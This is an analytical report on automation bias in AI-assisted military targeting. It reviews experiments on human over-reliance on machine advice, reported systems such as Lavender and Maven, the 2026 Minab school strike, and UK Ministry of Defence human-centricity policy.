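In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and, in a separate incident, a US Navy F/A-18. Three people died. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the incidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" equipment, which should distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The paper describes a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The established practice of defaulting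 to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

On this account, over-reliance was partly an organisational habit, so telling individual operators to be more careful would have solved only part of the problem. Default settings also connect training with interface design. If crews normally train and work with the automated settings, they have to break from routine to question the machine, and do so when they have the least time. Horowitz and Kahn's short summary does not separate the effect of training from that of the displays.

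Telling operators to trust machines less might have helped the Patriot crews, but it could have made the mistake aboard the Vincennes more likely. Operators need to know when to trust a system, which is harder to teach than general caution.

### Nine countries and one aircraft task

Horowitz and Kahn studied reliance on AI in a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's from features such as its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and some features were partly or completely hidden.

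In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation.

Reliance on AI first rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn measured background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent at the peak and 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. People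 who got every practice round wrong also relied on AI more, changing their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after its advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score.

The main measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it cannot show whether someone who changes less often is resisting bad advice or ignoring good advice. A smaller analysis separates changes that corrected a mistake from those that created one. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. That suggests that knowledge helps people choose when to defer, although the researchers observed people's existing background rather than assigning anyone to learn about AI.

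### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested people with a robot adviser whose advice was random. The researchers first showed participants images of civilians, including children, and of the devastation from a drone strike. Participants then saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, every one with a symbol that marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. Each person did this task 12 times.

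| | Students, in person | US adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost never changed their minds, and those who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident in it, even though the agreement was random and gave them no new information. In a real headquarters, an officer whose first impression happened to match a faulty system's output might stop looking for further evidence.

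The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, participants reversed their identifications in 67.9 per cent of cases when a talking humanoid disagreed, and in 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. Making a military system look less human would therefore probably do little to reduce over-reliance.

Participants were less likely to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to hold back. But participants often followed the robot whether it advised harm or restraint.

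The task was very different from military targeting. Participants had to remember symbols rather than analyse drone footage. They were not recruited for military expertise, and they did not learn during the experiment whether their answers were right. The researchers made the task hard enough to leave people unsure, and average confidence in first answers was about 55 per cent. The results show how readily uncertain people defer to a machine of unknown quality, but they do not give an error rate for trained analysts with better evidence.

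### West Point cadets and other recent evidence

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or under. To find avoidable mistakes, they looked only at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

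When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in 8.3 per cent of rounds (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the civilians in 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3), after adjustment for background in AI, attitudes to it, practice scores, age and sex. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians' responses.

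Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The result is encouraging but rests on only 20 mistakes by cadets, and it does not show that West Point's training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. Adjusting for AI background did not remove that difference, so knowledge of AI is unlikely to explain all of it. The civilians took part in 2022 and came from nine countries. The cadets had volunteered through an email from their course director and received a small amount of course credit. They had also answered 77 per cent of questions correctly during practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians. General military training, selection and motivation could all have contributed to the difference.

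The study's figures for algorithm aversion should be read more cautiously. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of all rounds analysed, and civilians in 45.1 per cent. About half of the advice was correct, so these figures imply that both groups rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. That rate seems too high for distrust alone to explain. The count probably includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

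People may be more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants who received advice from a robot often questioned its moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the advice blindly. But written explanations are weaker evidence than decisions, because people may not notice how much advice has influenced them. The contrast with Holbrook and colleagues' results may also reflect the kind of question, since someone who doubts that a robot understands right and wrong may still assume it is good at recognising images.

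In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they had to classify items without help. The bias also spread to ambiguous items. If the same thing happens to military analysts, switching off a faulty system would not be enough to restore their independent judgement, and training a replacement on their later decisions would be risky.

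### Time, information and authority to disagree

One officer would need about 983 hours to check the 5,900 flags in the earlier example of a district with 1,000 combatants, at ten minutes per flag. At 30 seconds per flag, the officer would need about 49 hours, but could do little more than look at the evidence the software had already selected.

Armed forces often want AI so that fewer people can do more work. Kahn and colleagues relay an estimate that 20 people using Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 staff. The smaller team may be just as good at producing targets, but its ability to question them depends on whether its commander uses the time saved for verification or for more attacks.

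A reviewer also needs information about the software's reliability. Suppose a person's first answers are right with probability a, the machine's are right with probability r, and their errors are independent. If they disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the person is:

a(1 − r) ÷ [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r]

The students in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment were right about 72 per cent of the time. A student who disagrees with a robot that guesses, and so is right half the time, still has a 72 per cent chance of being right. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the student's chance falls to about 22 per cent. With no other evidence, people should change their answer only if the machine is right more often than they are. Deferring to the robot made the students less accurate, but it was not necessarily foolish, because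 they knew neither their own accuracy nor the robot's.

A system's accuracy in the desert is a poor guide to its accuracy in snow, so an officer reviewing its output needs to know how it performs in the present conditions and for the people in view. The officer also needs evidence from outside the system. Decision-support software organises and filters information before anyone sees it, so a reviewer who looks only at what it presents may miss an error because the software has left out the contrary evidence.

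Errors sometimes enter long before the final approval. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes how agency in targeting is spread across people and networked systems in several places. The officer who approves an attack may never learn that another program shaped the list the target came from. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a proposal, raised in the discussion of Blanchard's work, to track where different AI systems have informed smaller actions and how people have checked them.

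Even a well-informed officer needs the authority to reject the machine's recommendation. If officers must explain every rejection but not every approval, they have a reason to approve. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures could also instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who followed those procedures would trust it too much because of policy, so testing the operator for automation bias would miss the cause.

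Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. If operators who supervise with a veto think the same way, they may feel less responsible for failing to stop an automatic attack than for ordering one, and may therefore examine automatic attacks less carefully.

When the British ethics panel discussed this loss of influence in December 2025, its members wanted the Ministry to establish ways for people to disagree with the machine. Under the Ministry's 2022 policy, a system's duty holder should not accept responsibility for it unless satisfied that they can control it in proportion to its risks. That gives the duty holder grounds to refuse a whole system, but it doesn't by itself protect an operator who rejects one recommendation during an operation.

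### What the remedies achieve

Training has the most encouraging evidence of any remedy, although none of these studies randomly assigned soldiers to receive it. The gap between cadets and civilians was about ten percentage points, and training may account for only part of it. In the nine-country survey, people with a little background in AI relied on it more than people with none, so a very short course could increase confidence before it improves judgement. An armed force would need to test its operators after a course, using both correct and incorrect recommendations, to find out whether their judgement had improved or only their confidence.

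Information about a system's limits has had small or uneven effects. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, describing an AI as extensively tested raised the rate at which people changed their answers by 1.7 percentage points, with a larger effect among people who already trusted AI more. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, the robots told participants that they could make mistakes, and participants still reversed most of the answers the robots disagreed with. The warning may have helped a little, but there was no comparison group without it.

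These were general descriptions of the adviser. A display that shows uncertainty for each target could be more useful because it would direct an operator's attention to the doubtful cases, but the uncertainty estimates would have to be accurate. Showing operators the misplaced confidence of the US Air Force's experimental target recogniser would probably have made over-reliance worse.

None of the military-themed experiments tested whether a second, independent source improves decisions. Some indirect evidence comes from Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, in which participants had less time and could not see one of the identifying features. In those rounds, they changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. People seem to rely more on a machine when they can see less for themselves. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found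 that the most effective designs encourage users to engage critically with outputs and verify them independently.

A second check helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of false identifications and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent. If both rely on the same mislabelled image, they may miss the same 20 per cent. The second review would then catch no further errors, but the reviewers' agreement would still increase confidence in the result.

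Forced justification is one of several methods that make people think before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such methods reduced over-reliance on AI, but the task was planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of thought before the AI gives its recommendation, or showing the recommendation only on request. They did not test either idea in their own simulation.

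In their experiments, participants recorded an answer and rated their confidence before the robot responded, yet they reversed more than half of the identifications it disagreed with. Committing to a first answer is therefore not enough to prevent overreliance when people are unsure and know little about the machine. It might work better if they also had to name the evidence for their final decision, including when they accept the machine's advice. Armed forces could test this in exercises by randomly assigning operators to different procedures and planting false recommendations among correct ones. They could then count how many false recommendations each group accepts and how many correct ones it rejects.

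## What do reported uses of AI in war show?

The armed force that uses an AI system in war holds most of the evidence about the system's errors and publishes little of it, whereas the organisers of an exercise know which recommendations are false because they planted them.

Official statements can show what a military admits to using and what its rules require, but not whether its officers follow those rules. Unnamed soldiers can describe daily practice, although readers cannot judge whether their units were typical. Leaked data can show what a program records, but seldom how often anyone acted on it. Outside investigators can usually establish what kind of weapon hit and who died. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, gives exact coordinates for a school in the Iranian town of Minab where missiles killed at least 157 people on 28 February 2026. An investigator would need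 the attacker's records to find out why the school was on a target list.

### Lavender and Gospel

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's military had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who, according to a copy of the article on Progressive Hub, had served in the war and worked directly with AI that generated targets. According to Fortune (2024), the investigation reported that Lavender had listed 37,000 people, with a claimed accuracy of 90 per cent. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts.

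Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) reportedly picks out buildings and facilities rather than people. An earlier +972 report, which The Conversation summarises, described it as generating targets "almost automatically", but the summary gives no error rate. Another program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when someone on Lavender's list went home.

If 90 per cent means that nine in ten of the people on the list belonged to an armed group, about 3,700 did not. The true number could be different, depending on how the military checked. If it had examined a random 300 names and found 270 correct, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, and the number of people wrongly listed could be from about 2,400 to 5,000. The figure also depends on whom the checkers counted as a member. They might have counted a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry as a correct match, although the law would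 normally protect him as a civilian. Because the 90 per cent figure is a single average, it is also no evidence for or against bias.

In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one officer said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the person was male. At that pace, a single officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. That check would catch a woman whom the program had wrongly marked as a fighter, but not a man. Almost everyone still wrongly marked after the review would therefore be male, whatever the pattern of the program's original errors.

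Much of the reported harm would have been possible even if Lavender had made no mistakes. According to a summary on Nordot, the officers said the military accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking Hamas member and as many as 100 in an attack on a commander. One officer quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024) said a listed man "immediately became a target" once he was at home. On these accounts, people decided to attack homes and set the limits on civilian deaths.

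In a rough calculation, a program that is right 90 per cent of the time would direct ten of every 100 attacks on low-ranking members at the wrong person. A limit of 15 civilian deaths per attack would permit up to 1,500 bystander deaths across those 100 attacks, only 150 of them in the ten mistaken attacks. The rules would still permit the other 1,350 deaths even if the program made no mistakes. These are upper limits rather than estimates of how many people died, but they show why a more accurate program might have protected few of the people near its targets.

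The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this account. Its website describes Lavender and Gospel as tools that help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. It says it is completely false that the tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them for unlawful strikes. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) records that the IDF rejects "outright" the charge that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. An article preserved in the AI Incident Database adds that Israeli rules require analysts to examine each target independently, and that the IDF had acknowledged in November that it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

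Both accounts describe software that combines intelligence and presents the result to an analyst. A rule that analysts must examine every target is also compatible with testimony that they spent 20 seconds on each. The accounts disagree about whether Lavender predicted who was a militant and whether analysts looked at the evidence behind its results. The program and a log of review times could settle both points, but outsiders don't have access to either.

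Documents have added only a little to what is known. *Gaza*, by Human Rights Watch, describes apparent operational data that its researchers found online in May 2024 and that the Israeli military seems to have posted by mistake. That September, Human Rights Watch (2024) still could not document when and where the military was using its digital tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. It did conclude that the tools apparently rely on continuous surveillance of everyone in Gaza. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, finds that the evidence points to a preference for speed over accuracy, but accepts that nobody can fully test the reported claims without access to the systems.

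### Maven in 2026

The published accuracy figures for Maven's image recognition are old and narrow. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) still relied on the 2024 Bloomberg figures, in which Maven recognised objects less reliably than human analysts did and fared much worse in bad weather. The figures measure how well Maven recognises objects in images, not how well it ranks targets or summarises intelligence, which it has since begun to do.

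Use of Maven has grown quickly. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds, and that language models raised the number of targets it could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. That is one target every 17 seconds, and checking each for ten minutes would take more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, which secures it a place in Pentagon planning and budgets, and pushed all branches of the armed forces to adopt it by September.

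Senior US officials confirmed that the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the war against Iran that began on 28 February, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Journalists disagree about what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did within Maven. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. The difference matters for bias because a consistent skew in the ranking would affect which places a whole force attacks first, while a mistake in one summary might mislead one analyst.

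By March the US government was replacing Claude with rival products after a dispute over Anthropic's restrictions on its use, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Different language models gave quite different advice in the simulated crises, so the Pentagon cannot assume that results from testing Maven with one model will hold for the next.

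### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The fullest public account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, and draws on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's unpublished internal inquiry.

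The building stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. By 2017, it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and staff loaded the site into Maven with that label.

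The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming aerial assault, which left less time to finalise targets, and American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. For reasons that remain unclear, some personnel relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of those teams, and the one at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one.

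Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compile target lists. In his account, AI would probably not have made this mistake, because comparing old and new satellite pictures by computer, or even searching the internet, could have revealed the school. It is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison.

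That is a good argument that better software could have helped. Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. But over-reliance may still have contributed, because people can create an error that others then fail to look for, thinking a machine will. The officials who allege over-reliance worked on the inquiry, whereas Albergotti published less than three weeks after the strike, so their account of how Central Command used Maven deserves more weight. Maven's use in the campaign is confirmed, but its contribution to this strike remains disputed, and the Pentagon has not released the report.

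Even the reason for the attack is uncertain. One person told the Washington Post that planners had identified the building as a factory. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found that American forces had recklessly disregarded a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, and it found reasonable grounds to call the attack a war crime. Sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, officials could have foreseen the error regardless of what Maven did.

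The known failure at Minab involved bias in the neutral sense, though not an error in image recognition. Every site on an old target list once looked military, so when a site changes use, the outdated entry endangers the civilians who move in. If 0.5 per cent of the sites had become civilian without anyone updating their entries, a force that attacked 1,000 targets would hit about five such places, and one that attacked 5,000 would hit about 25. The strike is weaker evidence that the software was unpredictable. Maven's users misunderstood what it would check, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that it processed this entry differently from the others.

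### Cases where AI's part is unknown

The UN mission also examined a strike the same day on a sports centre in the Iranian town of Lamerd, which killed or injured 22 civilians. It attributed the strike to the United States and called it indiscriminate. Central Command says it launched no strikes into Lamerd that day. Reuters' account of the findings does not mention AI, and the use of Maven elsewhere in the campaign does not show that it was used in this attack.

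According to Lawfare, Maven reportedly supported the American operation that captured President Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in early 2026. Without a record of what the software recommended, the success or failure of such an operation is weak evidence of how accurate the software was.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

A small attack drone usually sends video by radio to a pilot, who steers it. Jamming, or a hill or building in the way as the drone descends, can break that connection. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone through this last part of the flight. The pilot selects an object on the screen while the connection still works, and the drone then follows the object by comparing each new camera image with the previous one.

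This is easier for software than automatic target recognition because a person has already chosen the target. It can still fail, since smoke may hide the object or the tracker may switch to a similar vehicle next to it. If jamming has cut the connection, the pilot cannot correct the mistake or call off the attack. A drone takes 18 seconds to fly its last 500 metres at 100 kilometres an hour, which is long enough for a civilian car to drive up beside the target.

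Automatic recognition has had trouble with camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. This is one manufacturer's estimate, unsupported by a count of targets or false alarms, but he has little commercial reason to make the technology sound worse than it is. His estimate is also consistent with the trouble Maven's algorithms had with snow and damaged tanks in Ukraine.

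Camouflage can make a detector's alerts less reliable even if the number of false alerts stays the same, because soldiers hide their vehicles and civilians mostly don't. If a detector finds 90 military vehicles and wrongly flags 50 civilian ones, 64 per cent of its alerts are right. If better camouflage halves the number of military vehicles it finds, only 47 per cent are right. A force that then lowers the alert threshold to find the missing targets would put more civilian vehicles at risk.

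Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said that it leaves the final strike decision to an operator. Matviyuk said the reason was to protect civilians, though his company is also working to reduce the operator's role. Jamming can weaken this safeguard, because an operator who must decide before the connection fails can only approve the scene as it looks at that moment. How well the safeguard works then depends on how far the drone still has to fly and how quickly the scene can change.

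### Data that would measure either risk

These cases contain evidence of hurried checking, outdated intelligence and rules that allowed many civilian deaths. None of them provides error rates for different groups of civilians, or a comparison between a system's performance in battle and what its users had expected.

To measure bias, an investigator would need to know how the software classified civilians in each group, including those it never flagged. A list of the people an army attacked is not enough, because it omits civilians the software correctly did not flag. The records would have to link each classification to the person's age, sex, ethnicity or disability, to the reviewer's decision, and to an independent finding of whether the person was a civilian or a fighter, which is the hardest to obtain. If an army instead counts a dead man as a fighter because its software flagged him,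 the software will appear to have been right.

If the true false-positive rates were 5 per cent for one group and 10 per cent for another, investigators would need to check only about 430 known civilians from each to have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting smaller differences would require far larger samples. An army would also have to keep these sensitive records secure, since a database of civilians by ethnicity or disability could be used to choose victims.

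To measure unpredictability, testers would have to record the error rate they expected before each operation, along with the terrain, the weather and the software version, and then compare that rate with the actual one. If they expected 5 per cent of flags to be wrong, and the actual rates were 1 per cent in one district and 9 per cent in another, the average over equal numbers of flags would match the forecast, even though the commander in the second district had faced nearly twice the expected rate.

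Investigators would also need a random sample of all the targets that the software proposed, including those that reviewers rejected. Journalists and UN missions mostly examine strikes that kill many civilians, so their cases cannot show how often a system is wrong. A company's list of successes, by contrast, leaves out the failures. Palantir's new function has caught some anomalies, but nobody can calculate how well it works without knowing how many entries it examined and how many errors it missed.

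Pentagon officials plan to withhold the Minab report until after the November 2026 midterm elections at the earliest, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. Even a full report would cover only one of the more than 1,000 targets that American forces hit in those 24 hours. The records of the others would show how many more entries were out of date.

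## What does the human-centricity principle require?

British policy requires the Ministry of Defence to examine how each AI system affects people, including the people its forces attack. The human-centricity principle sets out whose interests count and what an assessment should weigh, but leaves those responsible for a system to judge how much harm is acceptable.

### The wording of the principle

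The principle's one-sentence statement imposes only a procedural duty to assess and consider the impact. An official who carefully considered a forecast of many civilian deaths and approved the system anyway would comply with that statement. Two explanatory paragraphs beneath it set further expectations.

In those paragraphs, the UK Ministry of Defence names three groups: its own personnel, civilians and "targets of military action". Because targets are included, the Ministry has to consider how its software treats an enemy soldier even when the law allows British forces to kill him, for example whether the software could recognise that he is surrendering. The three groups are examples, and the principle covers everyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it. *What does Human Centricity mean in the context of AI development*, one of a set of training cards made with the Ministry's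 science laboratory, Dstl, adds society as a whole.

The Ministry must treat all these people with respect, which it explains as assessing the effects on people carefully, taking full account of human diversity, and making the effects as positive as possible. Respect, as the Ministry explains it, is therefore not a separate test that could rule out a system regardless of its benefits. The training card links respect to human dignity, which raises a harder dispute about whether an AI weapon can respect the people it attacks.

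The clause on diversity is easiest to apply to services. Another card, *How can we take into account "human diversity"?*, recommends fitting a system to its local context, giving groups equal access to its benefits, guarding against bias and auditing the results. Its examples include regional dialects, healthcare and loans. Civilians near a target receive no service, so the nearest equivalent for them is equal protection from error. But measures of equal error conflict when the proportion of combatants differs between groups, and the clause does not specify which measure to use.

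The principle gives clearer guidance about people's different needs. *How do we balance or choose between competing Principles?* discusses the legal duty to warn civilians before some attacks. A warning does little for people who are too infirm to leave, whose route is blocked or who suspect a trap. Planning software that treated every warned district as empty would ignore these differences.

Making effects "as positive as possible" is a stricter requirement than doing more good than harm. Suppose two versions of a detector both prevent more deaths than they cause, and the only difference is that one wrongly flags half as many civilians. The Ministry should choose that one. The choice is harder if one version better protects British soldiers and the other better protects civilians, because the principle doesn't rank the two groups.

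Under the last clause, the effects should prioritise human life and wellbeing, along with wider concerns such as the environment, "while taking account of military necessity". In law, necessity limits force. *How do we balance military effectiveness with broader impacts on humans* describes it as a prohibition on wasteful and pointless destruction, and adds that an army that could reach its goal only by breaking the law of war would have to accept failure. If the phrase has this legal meaning, it does not permit harming people for convenience. A looser reading would allow military need to be weighed against life and wellbeing.

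The Ministry's later directive is closer to the looser reading. It tells project teams to consider operational effectiveness and accepts that ethical risks may require trade-offs with military requirements, as long as those trade-offs are lawful. Operational effectiveness and military requirements are both broader than legal necessity.

### Paragraphs 52 to 55 of JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, turns the human-centricity principle into instructions in four paragraphs. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended good practice.

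Paragraph 52 requires a team to identify everyone who interacts with the system or is affected by its development or use. Including development covers people whom a reader of the 2022 policy could easily forget, such as villagers who appear in training footage and workers who label it. The team must then assess the impact on each group to ensure that the effects are as positive as possible and that the benefits outweigh any harm.

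JSP 936 does not specify whether the benefits must outweigh the harm for each group or only overall. A test for each group cannot apply to enemy fighters, because weapons almost never benefit the people they are meant to kill. But an overall test would let a large benefit to soldiers hide serious harm to a small group of civilians. A sensible team would report the balance for each group separately, even if it then made one overall judgement.

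Under paragraph 53, the assessment should consider the listed human-security factors, such as health and access to food. This is a recommendation, so a team that left out a factor would need a good reason but would not automatically breach the directive.

Paragraph 54, which is compulsory, requires the team to analyse the impact of each mode or level of autonomy when a system has several. For example, an operator's hesitation can have opposite effects on the people in an aircraft depending on whether the Patriot is in manual or auto-fire mode.

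Paragraph 55 separates wider harm from a weapon's intended military effects. If a missile destroys an ammunition store and kills its guards, those effects are intended, but if the explosion also cuts off a village's water supply, that is wider harm. The Ministry adds that, even when forces use a weapon as intended, the benefit of using AI should be clearly shown to outweigh the wider harm, given the information available in the circumstances.

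This limits the protection the principle gives enemy fighters. They count as people the system affects, but their deaths in a lawful attack are an intended effect, which paragraph 55 treats separately from harm. The assessment can still cover attacks on fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and suffering that serves no military purpose. An attack on a civilian whom the software mistakes for a fighter clearly counts as harm, because nobody intended to attack a civilian.

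### Seven human-security factors, or eight

JSP 936 refers to seven factors but lists eight. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 985 Human Security in Defence* (2024), its policy on protecting people and communities as well as states, explains the difference. The United Nations Development Programme set out seven factors in 1994, and the Ministry later added information as an eighth, calling the result "seven plus one". JSP 936 apparently uses the expanded list but keeps the original count.

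The eight factors, with a question that each might raise about a surveillance drone, are:

- Personal or physical: could a wrong identification lead to an attack on a civilian?
- Political: could a government use the footage to find protesters?
- Economic: will farmers or drivers stop working because they fear that the drone will mistake them for fighters?
- Cultural or community: does the software mistake religious gatherings for military ones?
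- Health: do people avoid clinics because they think the drone is watching them?
- Food: could the software mistake food lorries for military convoys?
- Environmental or climate: how much energy do training and operation use?
- Informational: could false identifications spread as if they were confirmed facts?

*What does it mean to assess and consider Human Centricity*, the training card on these factors, explains only the original seven, although it mentions "informational integrity" in passing. A team working through the card's numbered headings could therefore overlook the information factor, which is perhaps the closest to what AI does. In the earlier, 2021 edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 985 Human Security in Defence*, information insecurity includes manipulation, the denial of information and the disruption when people suddenly lose access to data.

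JSP 936 also shortens some factors so much that they lose much of their relevance to war. The 2021 edition of JSP 985 includes safe water, medical services and disease prevention under health. JSP 936 refers to preventing illness by maintaining a "healthy lifestyle", which has little relevance in a town whose hospital has lost its electricity. The 2021 edition also connects community insecurity with sectarian and ethnic violence, while JSP 936 mentions only traditional relationships with cultural heritage. Someone assessing a system for use in an ethnic conflict would therefore be better off using JSP 985.

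### A target-recognition aid on a surveillance drone

Suppose an army wants to fit an unarmed surveillance drone with software that marks possible military vehicles and armed people in live video. Operators pass sightings to a headquarters, which may order an attack by other means. The system has two modes. Overlay mode shows the operator the full video with boxes around the detections, while filter mode shows only short clips of them.

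The table gives a first assessment for four groups. The entries are illustrations, not findings about a real system.

| Group | Possible benefits | Possible harms | Possible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Fewer hours spent watching empty ground; fewer missed vehicles | Over-reliance on the software; loss of skill; distress from taking part in more attacks | Train with planted errors; limit workloads; provide psychological support |
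| Civilians | Fewer mistaken attacks, if the software improves identification | False identification; failure to detect people near a target; constant surveillance | Compare error rates between groups; require a second source; delete footage that is no longer needed |
| Enemy fighters | A better chance that someone notices a surrender or a serious wound, if the software can detect them | Attack after surrender or incapacity | Train and test the software on different ways of surrendering; look again just before an attack |
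| People whose data trained it | Perhaps fewer errors affecting them or people like them | Filming without consent; reuse of their images; identification by a hostile group | Blur faces where possible; restrict reuse; use synthetic images if tests support this |

The listed harms leave out the fighters' increased risk of being found and lawfully attacked because that is the system's intended military effect. A full assessment would need more rows, such as for soldiers on the ground who depend on the drone's warnings and workers who label its footage.

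The changes can also conflict. Blurring faces protects the people in the training footage but may make the software worse at detecting people. A second source protects civilians, but soldiers under fire may have to wait for it. The table shows these conflicts but not how to resolve them.

The two modes need separate assessments. Suppose 100 civilians are near a suspected target, and the software misses 30 of them. In overlay mode, the operator can see the whole scene and notices half of those 30, so 15 remain unseen. In filter mode, the clips happen to leave out all 30. The software is equally accurate in both modes, but the headquarters would underestimate the number of civilians by 30 in filter mode and by 15 in overlay mode. The team could allow filter mode for searching uninhabited areas and require the full video before any attack.

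Two modes, four groups and eight factors produce 64 combinations. Few teams could examine all of them in depth, and according to the training cards, not every factor will be relevant to every project. A team under pressure may drop the combinations that are hardest to investigate, such as the effect of surveillance on food markets in enemy territory, instead of the least important ones.

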